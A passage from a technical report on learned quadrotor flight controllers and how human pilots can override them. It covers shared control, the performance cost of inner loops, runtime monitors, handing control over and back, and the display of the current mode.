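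In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotors*, Xing, Geles and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to race through gates, recover to a hover from high speed and follow a commanded velocity. One part of the network processes the 19 numbers that all three tasks need, such as the drone's position, velocity and body rates. Another part processes the numbers specific to each task, including a code that identifies it. A shared final part combines the results into a thrust-and-body-rate command for Betaflight. During training, each task also had its own critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The drone doesn't carry the critics in flight.

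The policy succeeded in all five real flights of each job, with motion-capture cameras measuring the drone's position. In one variant, the job-specific part of the network did not receive the shared information about the drone's motion. It could still recover from high speed and follow velocity commands, but it crashed in every race. Xing and colleagues suggest that when jobs conflict, the network learns the easier ones. Adding a manual mode could therefore make the navigation worse, or the navigation could make the manual mode worse, so an assessor should test each mode of the finished network separately.

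This policy has no bank-angle command, so the pilot can get a 20-degree bank only indirectly, by selecting velocity tracking and raising the commanded sideways speed by 3.6 metres per second every second. Ignoring drag, the drone must bank about 20 degrees to keep up. But the tested commands went up to only 15 metres per second, which the drone would reach in about four seconds. If the pilot then holds the commanded speed constant, the drone levels off until it leans just enough to overcome drag. This would be a reasonable way to move away from a crowd, but not to hold a bank angle.

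The policy in *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) does accept attitude commands. In flights with a common hobbyist quadrotor frame, ArduPilot's position and velocity controllers supplied the commanded angles. The policy followed commands of up to about 30 degrees. In 13 free-fall trials, the researchers disabled the rotors for one to three seconds, and each time the policy restarted them and stabilised the drone.

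A pilot's stick could supply the same commands as ArduPilot. A 20-degree bank should present no difficulty, but a 45-degree bank might, because the policy responded less strongly than commanded beyond about 30 degrees. The researchers recommended training on a wider range. The stick's full travel should match the range of commands the network has learned to follow, or part of it will do less than the pilot expects in an emergency.

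Combining this attitude command with a waypoint command, and adding a flag to select between them, would give one policy both modes the task needs. The pilot would set the flag to manual and the bank to 20 degrees, and the network would hold that bank instead of steering for the waypoint. Changing the bank input while the flag is still set to navigation might have no effect, so a single switch should control both. Training should also include mid-flight flag changes, since otherwise the network's first one will come when a pilot takes over.

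The drawback is that both modes use the same weights and largely the same inputs. If a bad position estimate disrupts navigation, it may also disrupt manual mode, unless the network has learned to ignore position when the flag is set to manual. Switching the flag therefore changes the network's goal but doesn't give the pilot an independent takeover path. With the policy that Xing and colleagues built, a pilot could command Betaflight's body-rate controller directly if the network failed in every mode. A policy that does the stabilising itself needs a separate fallback controller.

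### Blending the pilot's command with the policy's

In shared control, the pilot and the policy steer at the same time. The simplest method is a weighted average. If both supply a bank angle, the inner loop receives

φ = αφ_pilot + (1 − α)φ_policy

where α is the pilot's share, from 0 to 1. The policy can be one trained only to navigate, as long as its output is a quantity that the pilot can also command. Averaging 20 degrees of bank with an abstract code would make no sense.

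Equal shares work badly for the 20-degree task. When the pilot starts to turn right, the policy commands a left bank to get back on course. If the pilot commands 20 degrees right and the policy commands 10 degrees left, the average is 5 degrees right, so the pilot has to command 50 degrees to get 20. As the aircraft moves further off course, the policy may command 20 degrees left, and the pilot has to command 60. The pilot must keep changing the command to hold a steady bank and cannot see what the policy will command next. An average can also be worse than either choice. If the pilot steers left of a tree and the policy steers right of it, the average may take the aircraft into it.

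Adding commands together works better when they serve the same purpose. In the early experiments by Hwangbo and colleagues, for example, the network and the attitude controller both helped stabilise the drone. A pilot who overrides a navigation policy usually wants to go somewhere other than where the policy is steering, so adding their commands works less well.

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) offers a more refined method, in which a network estimates the total reward likely to follow each possible action. The software discards actions whose estimates are too low and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the pilot's input. This helps poor pilots while leaving good ones nearly full control. In training, the network received the pilot's input along with its other observations, so it could learn to infer what the pilot was trying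 to do. The researchers tested the method with 12 people playing a video game and 4 flying a real quadrotor.

Under this method, the reward determines whether the pilot gets 20 degrees of bank. If the reward measures only progress to a preset waypoint, a turn away from the waypoint has a low value, and the software may reject the command the pilot intervened to give. If it measures only safety, such as distance from the ground and obstacles, the software allows the turn unless it would cause a crash. A designer who wants both a navigation policy and a helpful filter should therefore train them on separate rewards. The filter's estimates must also be accurate in an emergency, when the aircraft may be damaged or its position estimate wrong.

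Simple averaging is dangerous when the policy fails. If the policy's output sticks at 30 degrees of left bank and the shares are equal, the pilot has to ask for 70 degrees right to get 20. The pilots in the 737 MAX accidents similarly had to work against MCAS. A blended design therefore needs a switch that sets α, the pilot's share, to 1 and so removes the policy's contribution. If the inner loop is conventional, the pilot then has the same control as one who takes over from a learned outer loop.

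## What the pilot's interface costs in performance, training and equipment

A pilot's stick can connect to a conventional inner loop, but that loop also sits between the policy and the motors. Removing it can make a drone faster, but in the closest comparison on a real aircraft the average gain was only 0.3 percent. Most of the cost of a takeover path probably comes from testing, equipment and staff.

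### How an inner loop can slow a policy down

A motor saturates when it reaches full power, and higher commands then have no further effect. The lowest controller in the cascade determines what the aircraft loses when this happens. Suppose a policy commands 90 percent of maximum thrust during a sharp turn, and the body-rate controller has to raise two motors by 20 percentage points and lower the other two by 20. The motors would need to run at 110, 110, 70 and 70 percent.

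*Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) describes how the firmware of a 38-gram research drone, the Crazyflie Brushless, handles a command that would require more than full power from some motors. The firmware subtracts the largest excess from every motor, so a request for 120, 120, 80 and 80 percent becomes 100, 100, 60 and 60. The drone turns about as sharply as commanded, but its thrust falls to 80 percent, so it may sink or drift wide. A policy that commands the motors directly could set 100, 100, 80 and 80 instead, which keeps more of the thrust but halves the turning force. Either choice may be faster, depending on where the next gate is, and only such a policy can learn which to make.

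Designers can avoid most saturation by limiting the commands the policy can issue, but this also slows the aircraft, because flying the fastest route between two points requires running the motors at their limits much of the time.

### The Delft comparison

Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues at TU Delft measured this cost in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023). They trained one network to command motor speeds and another to send thrust and body-rate commands to a conventional inner loop. To keep the drone stable under the second network, they had to cap that network's commands at about 170 degrees per second of rotation and a thrust of 1.5 times the drone's weight. Each network made five flights of six laps around a small four-gate course, flying a Parrot Bebop, a consumer quadrotor with a flexible frame.

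| Time for six laps | End-to-end | Thrust and body rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 15.75 s | 17.14 s | 1.39 s |
| Real flights, mean of five | 17.35 s | 17.40 s | 0.05 s |
| Real flights, fastest | 17.09 s | 17.26 s | 0.17 s |

The end-to-end flights ranged from 17.09 to 17.52 seconds, so an average difference of 0.05 seconds could easily be due to chance. The end-to-end drone gained about 0.05 seconds on the first lap, while accelerating from a hover, and nothing measurable afterwards.

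Modelling errors eliminated the rest of the end-to-end drone's simulated advantage. It was 1.6 seconds slower in reality than in simulation, while the layered drone was only 0.26 seconds slower. A simulator for the end-to-end design has to predict what each motor and propeller will do, whereas one for the layered design needs to predict little more than how closely the inner loop follows a command, which Ferede and colleagues modelled as a lag of 0.03 seconds. The real layered drone also deviated from that model, but its inner loop corrected many of the errors in flight.

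The researchers also helped the end-to-end network by using flight data to correct the simulator and by giving the network running estimates of any unexpected thrust or twisting force. These estimates required a speed sensor on every motor. In an earlier test without such estimates, reported in *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control* (Ferede, de Croon and colleagues, 2023), the drone dived on the forward leg, picked up too much speed and overshot the waypoint because its real pitching force differed from the modelled one. Feeding the measured difference to the network greatly reduced the overshoot.

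### Racing since then

A TU Delft drone using direct motor control has since beaten every other AI team and three human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). It flew two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds and reached 100 kilometres per hour. Its control network has three layers of 64 units and runs on the flight-control board 500 times a second, so it can take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds. Bahnam and colleagues argue that removing the inner loop allowed faster flight because a conventional loop becomes unpredictable when the motors are near their limits.

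The race could not isolate the effect of direct motor control. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a modular rival that reached only 43 kilometres per hour in the main event, but its vision and planning also differed. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which goes directly from camera images to motor commands, claims only that direct control "may also enable more optimal performance".

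At the next championship, in January 2026, the Delft team's best lap took 12.832 seconds and TII Racing's took 12.032, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). A human pilot then beat TII's drone in a best-of-nine final, as Dajani (2026) reported in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Human racers normally fly through a body-rate loop, so a drone with one can evidently still win at this level.

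The fastest networks were also less dependable. The one that won the main event in 2025 completed five of its seven flights, and both crashes came after the accelerometer was overloaded. A slower network, which took about 23 seconds to fly the course, succeeded in 88 percent of 43 flights. Training on randomly varied drones makes a network more robust, but *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) found that the more the drones varied, the slower the network flew. Networks trained without this variation failed on real drones.

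Adjusting the inner loop may provide some of the speed that designers hope to gain by removing it. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues kept the Crazyflie's loop but raised its default thrust limit by a quarter, which cut the average time for 20 laps from 106.2 to 99.8 seconds. Giving the policy the battery voltage as an input reduced it to 95.2 seconds. The higher thrust limit alone saved 6 percent, far more than the Delft researchers gained on average by removing the loop, although the aircraft and courses were different.

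With the higher limit, the policy without a voltage input tracked the fastest circular course worse than it had with the default limit. The setting also scales the body-rate controller's corrections, so the drone would respond differently to a pilot who takes over. Someone should fly it by hand again after any change to the setting.

### Where layers help

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) compared three kinds of policy that had the same inputs and network design and differed only in their output. They trained ten policies of each kind and measured how far the drone strayed from its intended path. One test used the same simulator as training. For the other, they trained the policies on varied drones, then flew them in a more realistic simulator with a 20-millisecond delay.

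| Policy's output | Simulator | Error in hover | Error at up to 9 m/s | Error in a race at up to 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rotor thrusts | Same as training | 1.0 cm | 3.0 cm | 9.2 cm |
| Thrust and body rates | Same as training | 0.6 cm | 2.0 cm | 12.3 cm |
| Velocity | Same as training | 7.0 cm | 86 cm | 198 cm |
| Four rotor thrusts | More realistic, delayed | 11.3 cm | 17.6 cm | At least one of ten crashed |
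| Thrust and body rates | More realistic, delayed | 0.6 cm | 2.6 cm | 14.9 cm |
| Velocity | More realistic, delayed | 6.7 cm | 79 cm | 177 cm |

Direct control of rotor thrust was slightly better on the hardest course when the model was perfect, but much worse on every course when it was imperfect. On a real drone with a communication delay of 60 milliseconds, Kaufmann and colleagues could not fly the rotor-thrust policies, while the drone exceeded 45 kilometres per hour with the thrust-and-body-rate policies.

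The poor results for velocity commands matter less to a pilot than they seem to, because the pilot and the policy can enter the cascade at different layers. A policy can send body rates for agility, and a person who takes over can still use Position mode, as long as the conventional outer loop is on board and has a position estimate.

Huang and colleagues found in simulation that policies generally learned more slowly the more control layers they replaced. In a task that rewarded hitting a balloon, policies that commanded the rotors directly learned to crash into it without first learning to fly steadily. In navigation among tree trunks, policies that commanded velocity or thrust and body rates succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time. Policies that commanded attitude did badly in most tasks. Huang and colleagues suspect this was because of the attitude format, in which two different sets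 of four numbers describe the same orientation, so the result is no reason to deny a pilot a bank-angle command.

The largest difference in training time comes from a student project. Javeed and López Jiménez (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor*, tried to teach a simulated drone to fly to a point and hover. When the network commanded the motors, it had not learned the task after 10 million steps and more than 13 hours. When it only chose small movements for a PID controller to carry out, it learned in about 100,000 steps and an hour and a half. Other researchers have trained motor-level networks successfully, so the algorithm and the very simple reward probably contributed to the failure. But the second network also had an easier task, because it did not have to learn to balance the drone.

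### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from delay. On the hardest Zurich course, the drone had to rotate at up to 660 degrees per second. At that rate it would turn 40 degrees in 60 milliseconds, so a motor command based on its old attitude could push it the wrong way. The Delft racing network ran on the flight-control board itself, and at the same rate the drone would turn only 1.3 degrees between commands. An inner loop on the drone gives some of the same protection to a policy that runs more slowly or off the drone, because the loop reads the gyroscopes without waiting for the radio.

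The simulator's accuracy also matters because a policy that commands motors has no inner loop to correct for modeling errors, and measuring the drone's properties takes work. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) gives a measured model for training end-to-end controllers for a drone that cannot measure its own motor speeds. Even with that model, the researchers varied the simulated drone's inertia and motor response by 20 percent in one part of their training study.

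Whether controlling individual motors is worth the extra training depends on the task. It is valuable for a racing drone, which spends much of its time with its motors near saturation. A drone that inspects roofs or delivers parcels should rarely come near saturation, since it needs spare thrust for gusts. For that kind of work, keeping a conventional inner loop probably barely reduces performance and saves training time.

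Many researchers still make that choice. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) mainly use thrust-and-body-rate commands, partly because these transfer from simulation more easily than motor commands. The policy in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) sends them to Betaflight. "End-to-end" in that title means from the camera to the body-rate command, so the phrase isn't proof that a drone has no inner loop.

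### Adding manual commands to a network

A designer who does want a network to command the motors can still train it to obey a pilot. The extra size is easy to work out for PX4's experimental network, which has 15 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 4 outputs. The number of weights and constants is:

(15 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 4 + 4) = 1,024 + 2,080 + 132 = 3,236

A designer could add four inputs for the pilot's commands and three flags that select navigation, attitude control or body-rate control. Only the first layer would grow, by 7 × 64 = 448 weights, which take up less than 2 kilobytes of memory. This would raise the total number of weights by 14 percent, to 3,684. If computing time rises in proportion, the network's share of processor time would go from about 9 percent to about 10 percent.

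Testing grows much faster. With m modes there are m(m − 1) possible switches between them, so the designer has to test m + m(m − 1) = m² things. A network that only navigates has one thing to test, a network with one added manual mode has four, and this one, with three modes, has nine. If each needs five flights in each of ten conditions, such as strong wind or a low battery, the programme grows from 50 flights to 450. The designer may rule out some of the switches, but each mode still needs its own reward and realistic training commands. Because the modes share weights, correcting one later means testing the others again.

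Simulation can do part of this work. For the Delft racing networks, it predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not reproduce the vision system's errors. Those errors are the most likely to make a takeover necessary, so real flights remain important.

Giving the pilot a separate conventional controller avoids retraining the network, but the designer then has to test that controller and the transitions to and from it.

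### A second controller and its equipment

A fallback controller needs maintenance even if it never flies a mission. Huang and colleagues removed part of PX4's sensor correction because it interfered with their camera-based position estimate. A change like this, made for the policy, also alters the data that the conventional controllers receive, so someone has to retest them. Under a modular policy, the inner loop runs on every flight, so its faults can show up in normal use, but a complete fallback that runs only in emergencies can stay broken for months unless the operator tests it regularly.

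A pilot also needs independent sensors to catch faults, which adds to the equipment cost. On the Delft drone, camera cables bent under high thrust and touched other electronics, corrupting between 8 and 75 percent of the images on ten flights. In one case the camera failed completely and the drone crashed. A pilot watching through the same camera would have lost the picture too.

Extra equipment adds weight, which shortens the flight. For a given set of rotors, the ideal hovering power is proportional to weight^1.5. Adding 30 grams of backup computer and radio receiver to the 966-gram Delft drone would raise its hovering power by about 4.7 percent and cut its hovering time by about 4.5 percent. On the 38-gram Crazyflie, adding 2 grams would raise hovering power by 8 percent. A delivery drone already at its maximum weight would have to carry one gram less cargo for every gram of equipment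 added. Many drones already carry a receiver and a conventional autopilot, so the extra weight for them could be close to zero.

The radio link must meet stricter requirements when the pilot's commands enter lower in the control cascade. A supervisor can send a new waypoint once and wait, but a pilot flying by hand needs an uninterrupted stream of commands and usually live video. Security also matters more at the lower levels. Software can reject a false waypoint outside the permitted area, but a false body-rate command at PX4's default full stick would turn a drone upside down in a quarter of a second. Designers can reduce this risk by authenticating every message and limiting remote pilots to moderate bank angles. The bank limit also makes the aircraft easier to fly, but it rules out some recoveries.

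### Pilots and supervisors

Initial training may take less staff time than regular practice. The drone groups' plan for human pilots would require only five more hours' experience on each type of drone than the FAA's Part 108 proposal. For a company with 50 supervisors, that is a one-time total of 250 hours. An hour of practice a month for each supervisor would take 600 hours a year. Some of that practice should cover recognising failures, which gave airline pilots more trouble than handling the controls.

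The number of aircraft per person has a larger effect. The table uses illustrative figures of 24 aircraft in the air and labour at $40 an hour.

| Staffing | People on duty | Labour per aircraft per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot for each aircraft | 24 | $40.00 |
| One pilot for every three aircraft | 8 | $13.33 |
| One supervisor for the fleet and one standby pilot | 2 | $3.33 |
| One supervisor and no pilot | 1 | $1.67 |

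A standby pilot doubles the labour cost of the cheapest arrangement but adds only $1.67 per aircraft per hour. If each aircraft costs $20,000, the pilot covers their wages by saving one aircraft every 12,000 flight hours, not counting injuries avoided. With training and equipment included, the pilot would have to save aircraft more often to break even.

Sharing one pilot among 24 aircraft works if failures are rare and independent. Suppose each aircraft needs a takeover once in 1,000 hours and each takeover lasts five minutes. The chance that one of the other 23 aircraft also needs the pilot during those five minutes is about 0.2 percent. That figure would not hold if jamming or a shared fault in the policy affected several aircraft at once. The standby pilot also begins each takeover knowing nothing about the flight, and learning what is happening leaves less time to save the aircraft.

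## Handing control over and back

A takeover starts when a pilot or a runtime monitor detects a problem. The autopilot then has to accept the request for control, and a new controller has to start flying an aircraft that may be steeply banked and moving fast. Later, the learned controller may get control back. Any of these steps can cause a crash, even if both controllers work well on their own.

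### Noticing trouble in time

Many runtime monitors follow a design called the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, here the policy, with a simpler fallback controller. Switching logic checks the aircraft's state and switches to the fallback before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the monitor does not depend on how the policy works, so engineers can retrain the policy without verifying the monitor again. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback doesn't have to do the policy's job; for a delivery drone, stopping in a hover may be enough.

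The monitor has to act while the fallback can still save the aircraft. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the aircraft within the limits from then on. A drone flying at 15 metres per second towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because no controller can prevent the crash.

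Whether a state is recoverable depends on which controller takes over. A drone that leans back at angle θ to brake from speed v needs a distance of about v²/(2g tan θ). At 15 metres per second, a policy that can lean the drone 35 degrees can stop it in 16 metres. A fallback controller limited to 20 degrees needs 32 metres, so it cannot prevent a collision if it takes over between 16 and 32 metres from a wall, where the policy still could. A pilot with the same 20-degree limit and a two-second reaction time needs 62 metres.

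The designer can make the monitor switch at 32 metres, but this will sometimes interrupt a policy that would have braked later by itself. Capping the policy's speed at just under 11 metres per second would let the fallback stop in 16 metres too. Letting the fallback lean further would also shorten its stopping distance, but someone would have to show that it is dependable at those angles. In each case, the monitor needs a margin for how far the drone can travel between checks. With ten checks a second, the margin is 1.5 metres plus an allowance for the time the drone takes to lean back.

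Some monitors compare the aircraft's state with a recoverable region that engineers worked out beforehand. This takes little computing in flight, but the region is hard to calculate for a complicated aircraft, and engineers usually have to use one that is smaller than necessary. Other monitors repeatedly simulate what the fallback would do from the current state and check that the flight ends safely, such as in a hover or, for an aeroplane, a circle clear of obstacles. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

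Engineers also don't have to verify the fallback beforehand if its plans are checked in flight. If the newest plan fails the check, the aircraft can follow the last plan that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) used this approach with neural networks that steered groups of F-16s. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the researchers proved that the system as a whole prevented collisions.

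These checks have to finish in time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a learned safety certificate, a function meant to prove that a system will stay safe. Checking the certificate for every possible state is too slow, so the monitor checks only the states that the system could reach soon. If it takes a reading every ε seconds and the emergency response needs h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε. For a drone that takes readings every 0.1 seconds and needs two seconds to stop, each check must cover 2.2 seconds of possible flight and finish within 0.1 seconds. The method was tested on a satellite rendezvous, where events happen more slowly than in drone racing.

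### False alarms and missed alarms

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a Simplex-type monitor, but it protects against a human pilot's mistakes rather than a network's. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student who blacked out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

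The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They did so because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do that. In 1995, researchers tested when a pull-up would feel needless by having pilots dive at the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. The designers then aimed for the system to act less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a pull-up would still work.

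False alarms are hard to avoid because a monitor makes so many checks. If a policy needs a takeover once in 1,000 hours and the monitor checks ten times a second, it makes 36 million checks for each necessary takeover. Even one false alarm per million checks would then cause 36 needless takeovers for every necessary one. Requiring several bad readings in a row reduces false alarms, but it delays the response and may miss a brief failure. The right balance depends on what the takeover does. False alarms are more tolerable when the aircraft hovers over a field, which wastes a little battery, than when it makes a forced landing beside a road, which could hurt someone.

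A bad sensor can make the monitor itself dangerous, as MCAS showed. If the F-16's system received a false attitude reading, it could roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. It therefore stays inactive when a part it relies on has failed. This prevents the wrong manoeuvre but leaves the aircraft unprotected, so the pilot needs a warning.

ASTM F3269, a standard for monitors on uncrewed aircraft, covers designs with several recovery functions, such as avoiding the ground and staying out of a no-fly zone. Two of these functions may command different manoeuvres at once. If the software responds to the more urgent danger first, the drone may cross a forbidden boundary while it climbs away from a hill. Hobbs and colleagues regard Simplex monitors as a near-term route to approval, but they advise against using a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the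 monitor adds cost and parts that can fail.

### Requesting and granting control

A pilot can select PX4's neural mode from a menu or with a switch on the radio controller. As with PX4's other modes, the autopilot can refuse the request. Refusing is sensible when the pilot wants to start the policy, but it can be dangerous when the pilot wants to stop it. For example, if the position estimate fails and the autopilot refuses the pilot's request for Position mode, the failing policy keeps flying. It would be better for the autopilot to switch to the easiest mode that still works, perhaps Altitude mode, and tell the pilot which one.

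While the network is flying, the neural module turns off PX4's control allocation, so a switch to a conventional mode has to turn it back on before the pilot's commands can reach the motors. PX4 lets a custom mode postpone the autopilot's automatic failsafes. The neural module doesn't use this option, and a designer who wants a dependable takeover path should leave it unused.

### When the pilot and the policy disagree

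A switch that disconnects the policy is the clearest way to resolve conflicting commands from the pilot and the policy, as long as the pilot can reach the switch without looking. But a pilot in a hurry may grab the stick first, so the designer has to decide what happens when the stick moves while the policy is engaged.

FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, describes an airliner accident in which the autopilot counteracted the pilot's inputs during an abandoned landing, and the aircraft went out of control. It also reports the FAA's view that four business jet incidents, involving autopilot disconnection or pilot mistakes, could just as easily have been accidents. If the pilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot adjusts the tail to raise it, the danger can build up unnoticed, and the aircraft may pitch up sharply when the pilot lets go. According to the Federal Register (1999), an expert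 team had already identified hazardous interactions of this kind.

Pushing or pulling on the controls too lightly to disconnect the autopilot can itself be hazardous, and EASA's guidance discusses this case separately. *SE032*, a safety recommendation on autopilot design, calls for autopilots that yield to significant force on the controls but do not disconnect when they are properly correcting the flight path. *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot in a large helicopter. An FAA handbook advises pilots to let the autopilot work or disengage it, and not to try to "help" it.

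A drone pilot's stick usually has only a spring, so the software has to detect an intended takeover from how far the stick moves. Suppose the pilot gets control after holding the stick beyond 30 percent of its travel for 0.2 seconds. A light knock won't trigger a takeover, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second will travel 3 metres before it responds to the pilot. If full stick commands 35 degrees of lean, the pilot's first command will be at least 10 degrees, even if the pilot intended less.

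A vote among the pilot and the automatic controllers is a poor way to decide who flies. Voting suits computers that do the same calculation, like the YF-16's four channels, because a disagreement then means that something is faulty. A pilot and a learned policy may disagree only because they are steering for different places. If the policy and the fallback controller share a false position estimate, they will outvote the pilot even when the pilot can see that the aircraft is heading for a wall.

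The pilot should therefore be able to override the policy. Whether the pilot should also be able to override the monitor is less clear, because pilots make mistakes and black out. The F-16's designers let the system act without the pilot's permission, but also let the pilot interrupt the manoeuvre. A drone needs a further rule in case the radio link fails while the pilot is flying. If the last stick command was a 20-degree bank and the software keeps repeating it, the drone gains about 7 metres per second of sideways speed in two seconds. After a short gap in the signal, control should go to the fallback controller, not to the policy that the pilot has just switched off.

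### Changing controllers without a jolt

Suppose a policy is holding a quadrotor 40 degrees nose-down to fly fast, and the pilot takes over in Stabilized mode with the stick centred. A centred stick commands level flight, so the attitude error is 40 degrees. With a gain of 6 per second, the attitude controller immediately commands a rotation of 240 degrees per second, which may saturate the motors and reduce the total thrust. From the ground, the pilot sees the drone pitch up sharply and perhaps drop.

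The software can avoid this by starting the attitude setpoint at the current 40 degrees and moving it steadily to the angle set by the stick. The table is for an idealized drone that follows rate commands perfectly, holds its height and meets no air resistance.

| Time to fade in the stick command | Highest rotation rate demanded | Time until within 5 degrees of level | Forward speed gained while levelling |
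|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 degrees per second | 0.35 s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 140 degrees per second | 0.46 s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 76 degrees per second | 0.65 s | 3.2 m/s |

Fading the command in over half a second cuts the peak demand by two-thirds, but the drone takes 0.3 seconds longer to level and ends up 2 metres per second faster. The fade is worth using in open air, but not just short of a wall. A designer could use a short fade by default and cancel it when the pilot moves the stick sharply. Gradually blending the policy's commands with the pilot's would also soften the jolt, but it would keep a possibly faulty policy in control for another half second.

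The size of the jolt also depends on the mode. With the stick centred, the drone would stay 40 degrees nose-down and keep accelerating in Acro mode, but would brake to a halt in Position mode.

The throttle position also matters when the pilot takes over. At 40 degrees of lean, a drone needs 1.3 times its hovering thrust to keep its height. If the pilot's throttle is at the hover setting, the drone accelerates downward, initially at 2.3 metres per second squared, until it levels. If the throttle is at the bottom because nobody was using it, the motors slow to idle and the drone falls. To prevent this, the software could hold the current thrust until the pilot moves the throttle through the matching position.

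Stored values inside the controllers can cause a jolt even when the stick is in the right place. For example, a PID controller's integral term, which is based on accumulated error, may be out of date by the time the controller flies the aircraft again. In *PID::reset_I() and AP_PitchController::reset_I() appear to not be working*, a user of ArduPilot's aeroplane software describes deliberately letting the term build up in a stabilised mode on the ground, switching to manual for a while, and switching back. The elevator snapped to its old position, which in the air would have pitched the aeroplane without warning.

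Setting the term to zero isn't always right either, because it may be holding the aircraft level against an off-centre battery. A better method is to choose the starting value I₀ so that the new controller's first output equals the command u that the old one was sending:

I₀ = u − Pe − Dė

Here e is the error, ė is its rate of change, and P and D are the controller's gains. I₀ needs a limit in case the policy's last command was absurd. Matching the first output may not be enough, because the controller's output can still jump suddenly a moment later. Cheong and Safonov, engineers at the University of Southern California, address this by resetting the slow and fast parts of the controller separately. Under a modular policy, the body-rate controller has been running all along, so its stored values should already suit the aircraft.

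A network can also resume control with outdated information. RAPTOR's memory contains its estimate of the aircraft's properties, and a pilot may fly for several minutes before handing control back. If the memory stays frozen during that time, it may be out of date, for example because the aircraft has lost part of a propeller. If the software clears the memory, the network has to estimate those properties again in flight. Keeping the network running in the background may be better, but only if the software gives it the pilot's actual commands. Swift's network has no such memory, but it takes its own previous command as an input, so the software would have to replace that with the pilot's last command.

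US airliner rules give a useful standard for how large a jolt is acceptable when the autopilot disengages. Under eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the disturbance in normal conditions must be minor and well within the crew's ability to handle. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be larger and even cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill or strength.

### Knowing who is flying

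A pilot who wrongly thinks the policy is flying may leave the sticks alone while the drone drifts into a tree, and one who wrongly thinks it is off may keep pushing harder on a stick that does nothing. For airliners, the same rule requires an indication of the current mode and any change of mode, and the position of a selector switch does not count. The switch shows only what the pilot asked for, and the autopilot may have refused or a monitor may have changed controllers since.

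The display should take the mode from the controller that is actually driving the motors. It should also show why the mode last changed, because a pilot who doesn't know that the monitor switched off a failing policy may switch it straight back on. A sound used only for mode changes also helps, since a drone pilot is often watching the aircraft instead of the screen.

Accidental takeovers, such as a knock on the stick, do the least harm if they lead to a forgiving mode. It makes sense to let stick movement trigger only Position mode, with Altitude mode as the backup, and to keep harder modes such as Acro behind a guarded switch. The guard adds perhaps half a second, which a trained safety pilot might not accept.

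### Giving control back

Whether to hand control back depends on why the takeover happened. If a monitor took over because the policy flew too close to a wall, the policy may be fit to continue once the drone is clear, but if the policy was oscillating, it probably should not fly again until someone has examined it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the fallback in the traditional Simplex architecture keeps control permanently. The paper's own version can return control to the network and retrain it after a mistake.

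If a monitor returns control the moment the danger passes, the policy may fly back towards the wall, making the monitor take over again, and the drone jerks back and forth at the boundary. The usual solution is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking over. In the wall example, the monitor could take over at 34 metres and give control back only beyond 45. The F-16's system holds its manoeuvre until the jet is on a course clear of the ground.

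After a manual takeover, only a deliberate action should return control to the policy. If releasing the stick were enough, a pilot who paused to think would re-engage the policy by accident. The spring-loaded switch that PX4 recommends for trying RAPTOR is safer, because letting go of it disengages the policy.

The policy's goal also needs updating before the policy resumes control. If the waypoint hasn't changed since before the takeover, the drone may turn round and fly back over the crowd that the pilot steered away from. Garmin's *Basic Autopilot Operation* describes how an autopilot in crewed aircraft begins by holding the current attitude if the pilot has not selected any guidance. A navigation policy could follow this model by holding the drone's current position until someone confirms a new waypoint.

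### Whether training can teach a policy to avoid takeovers

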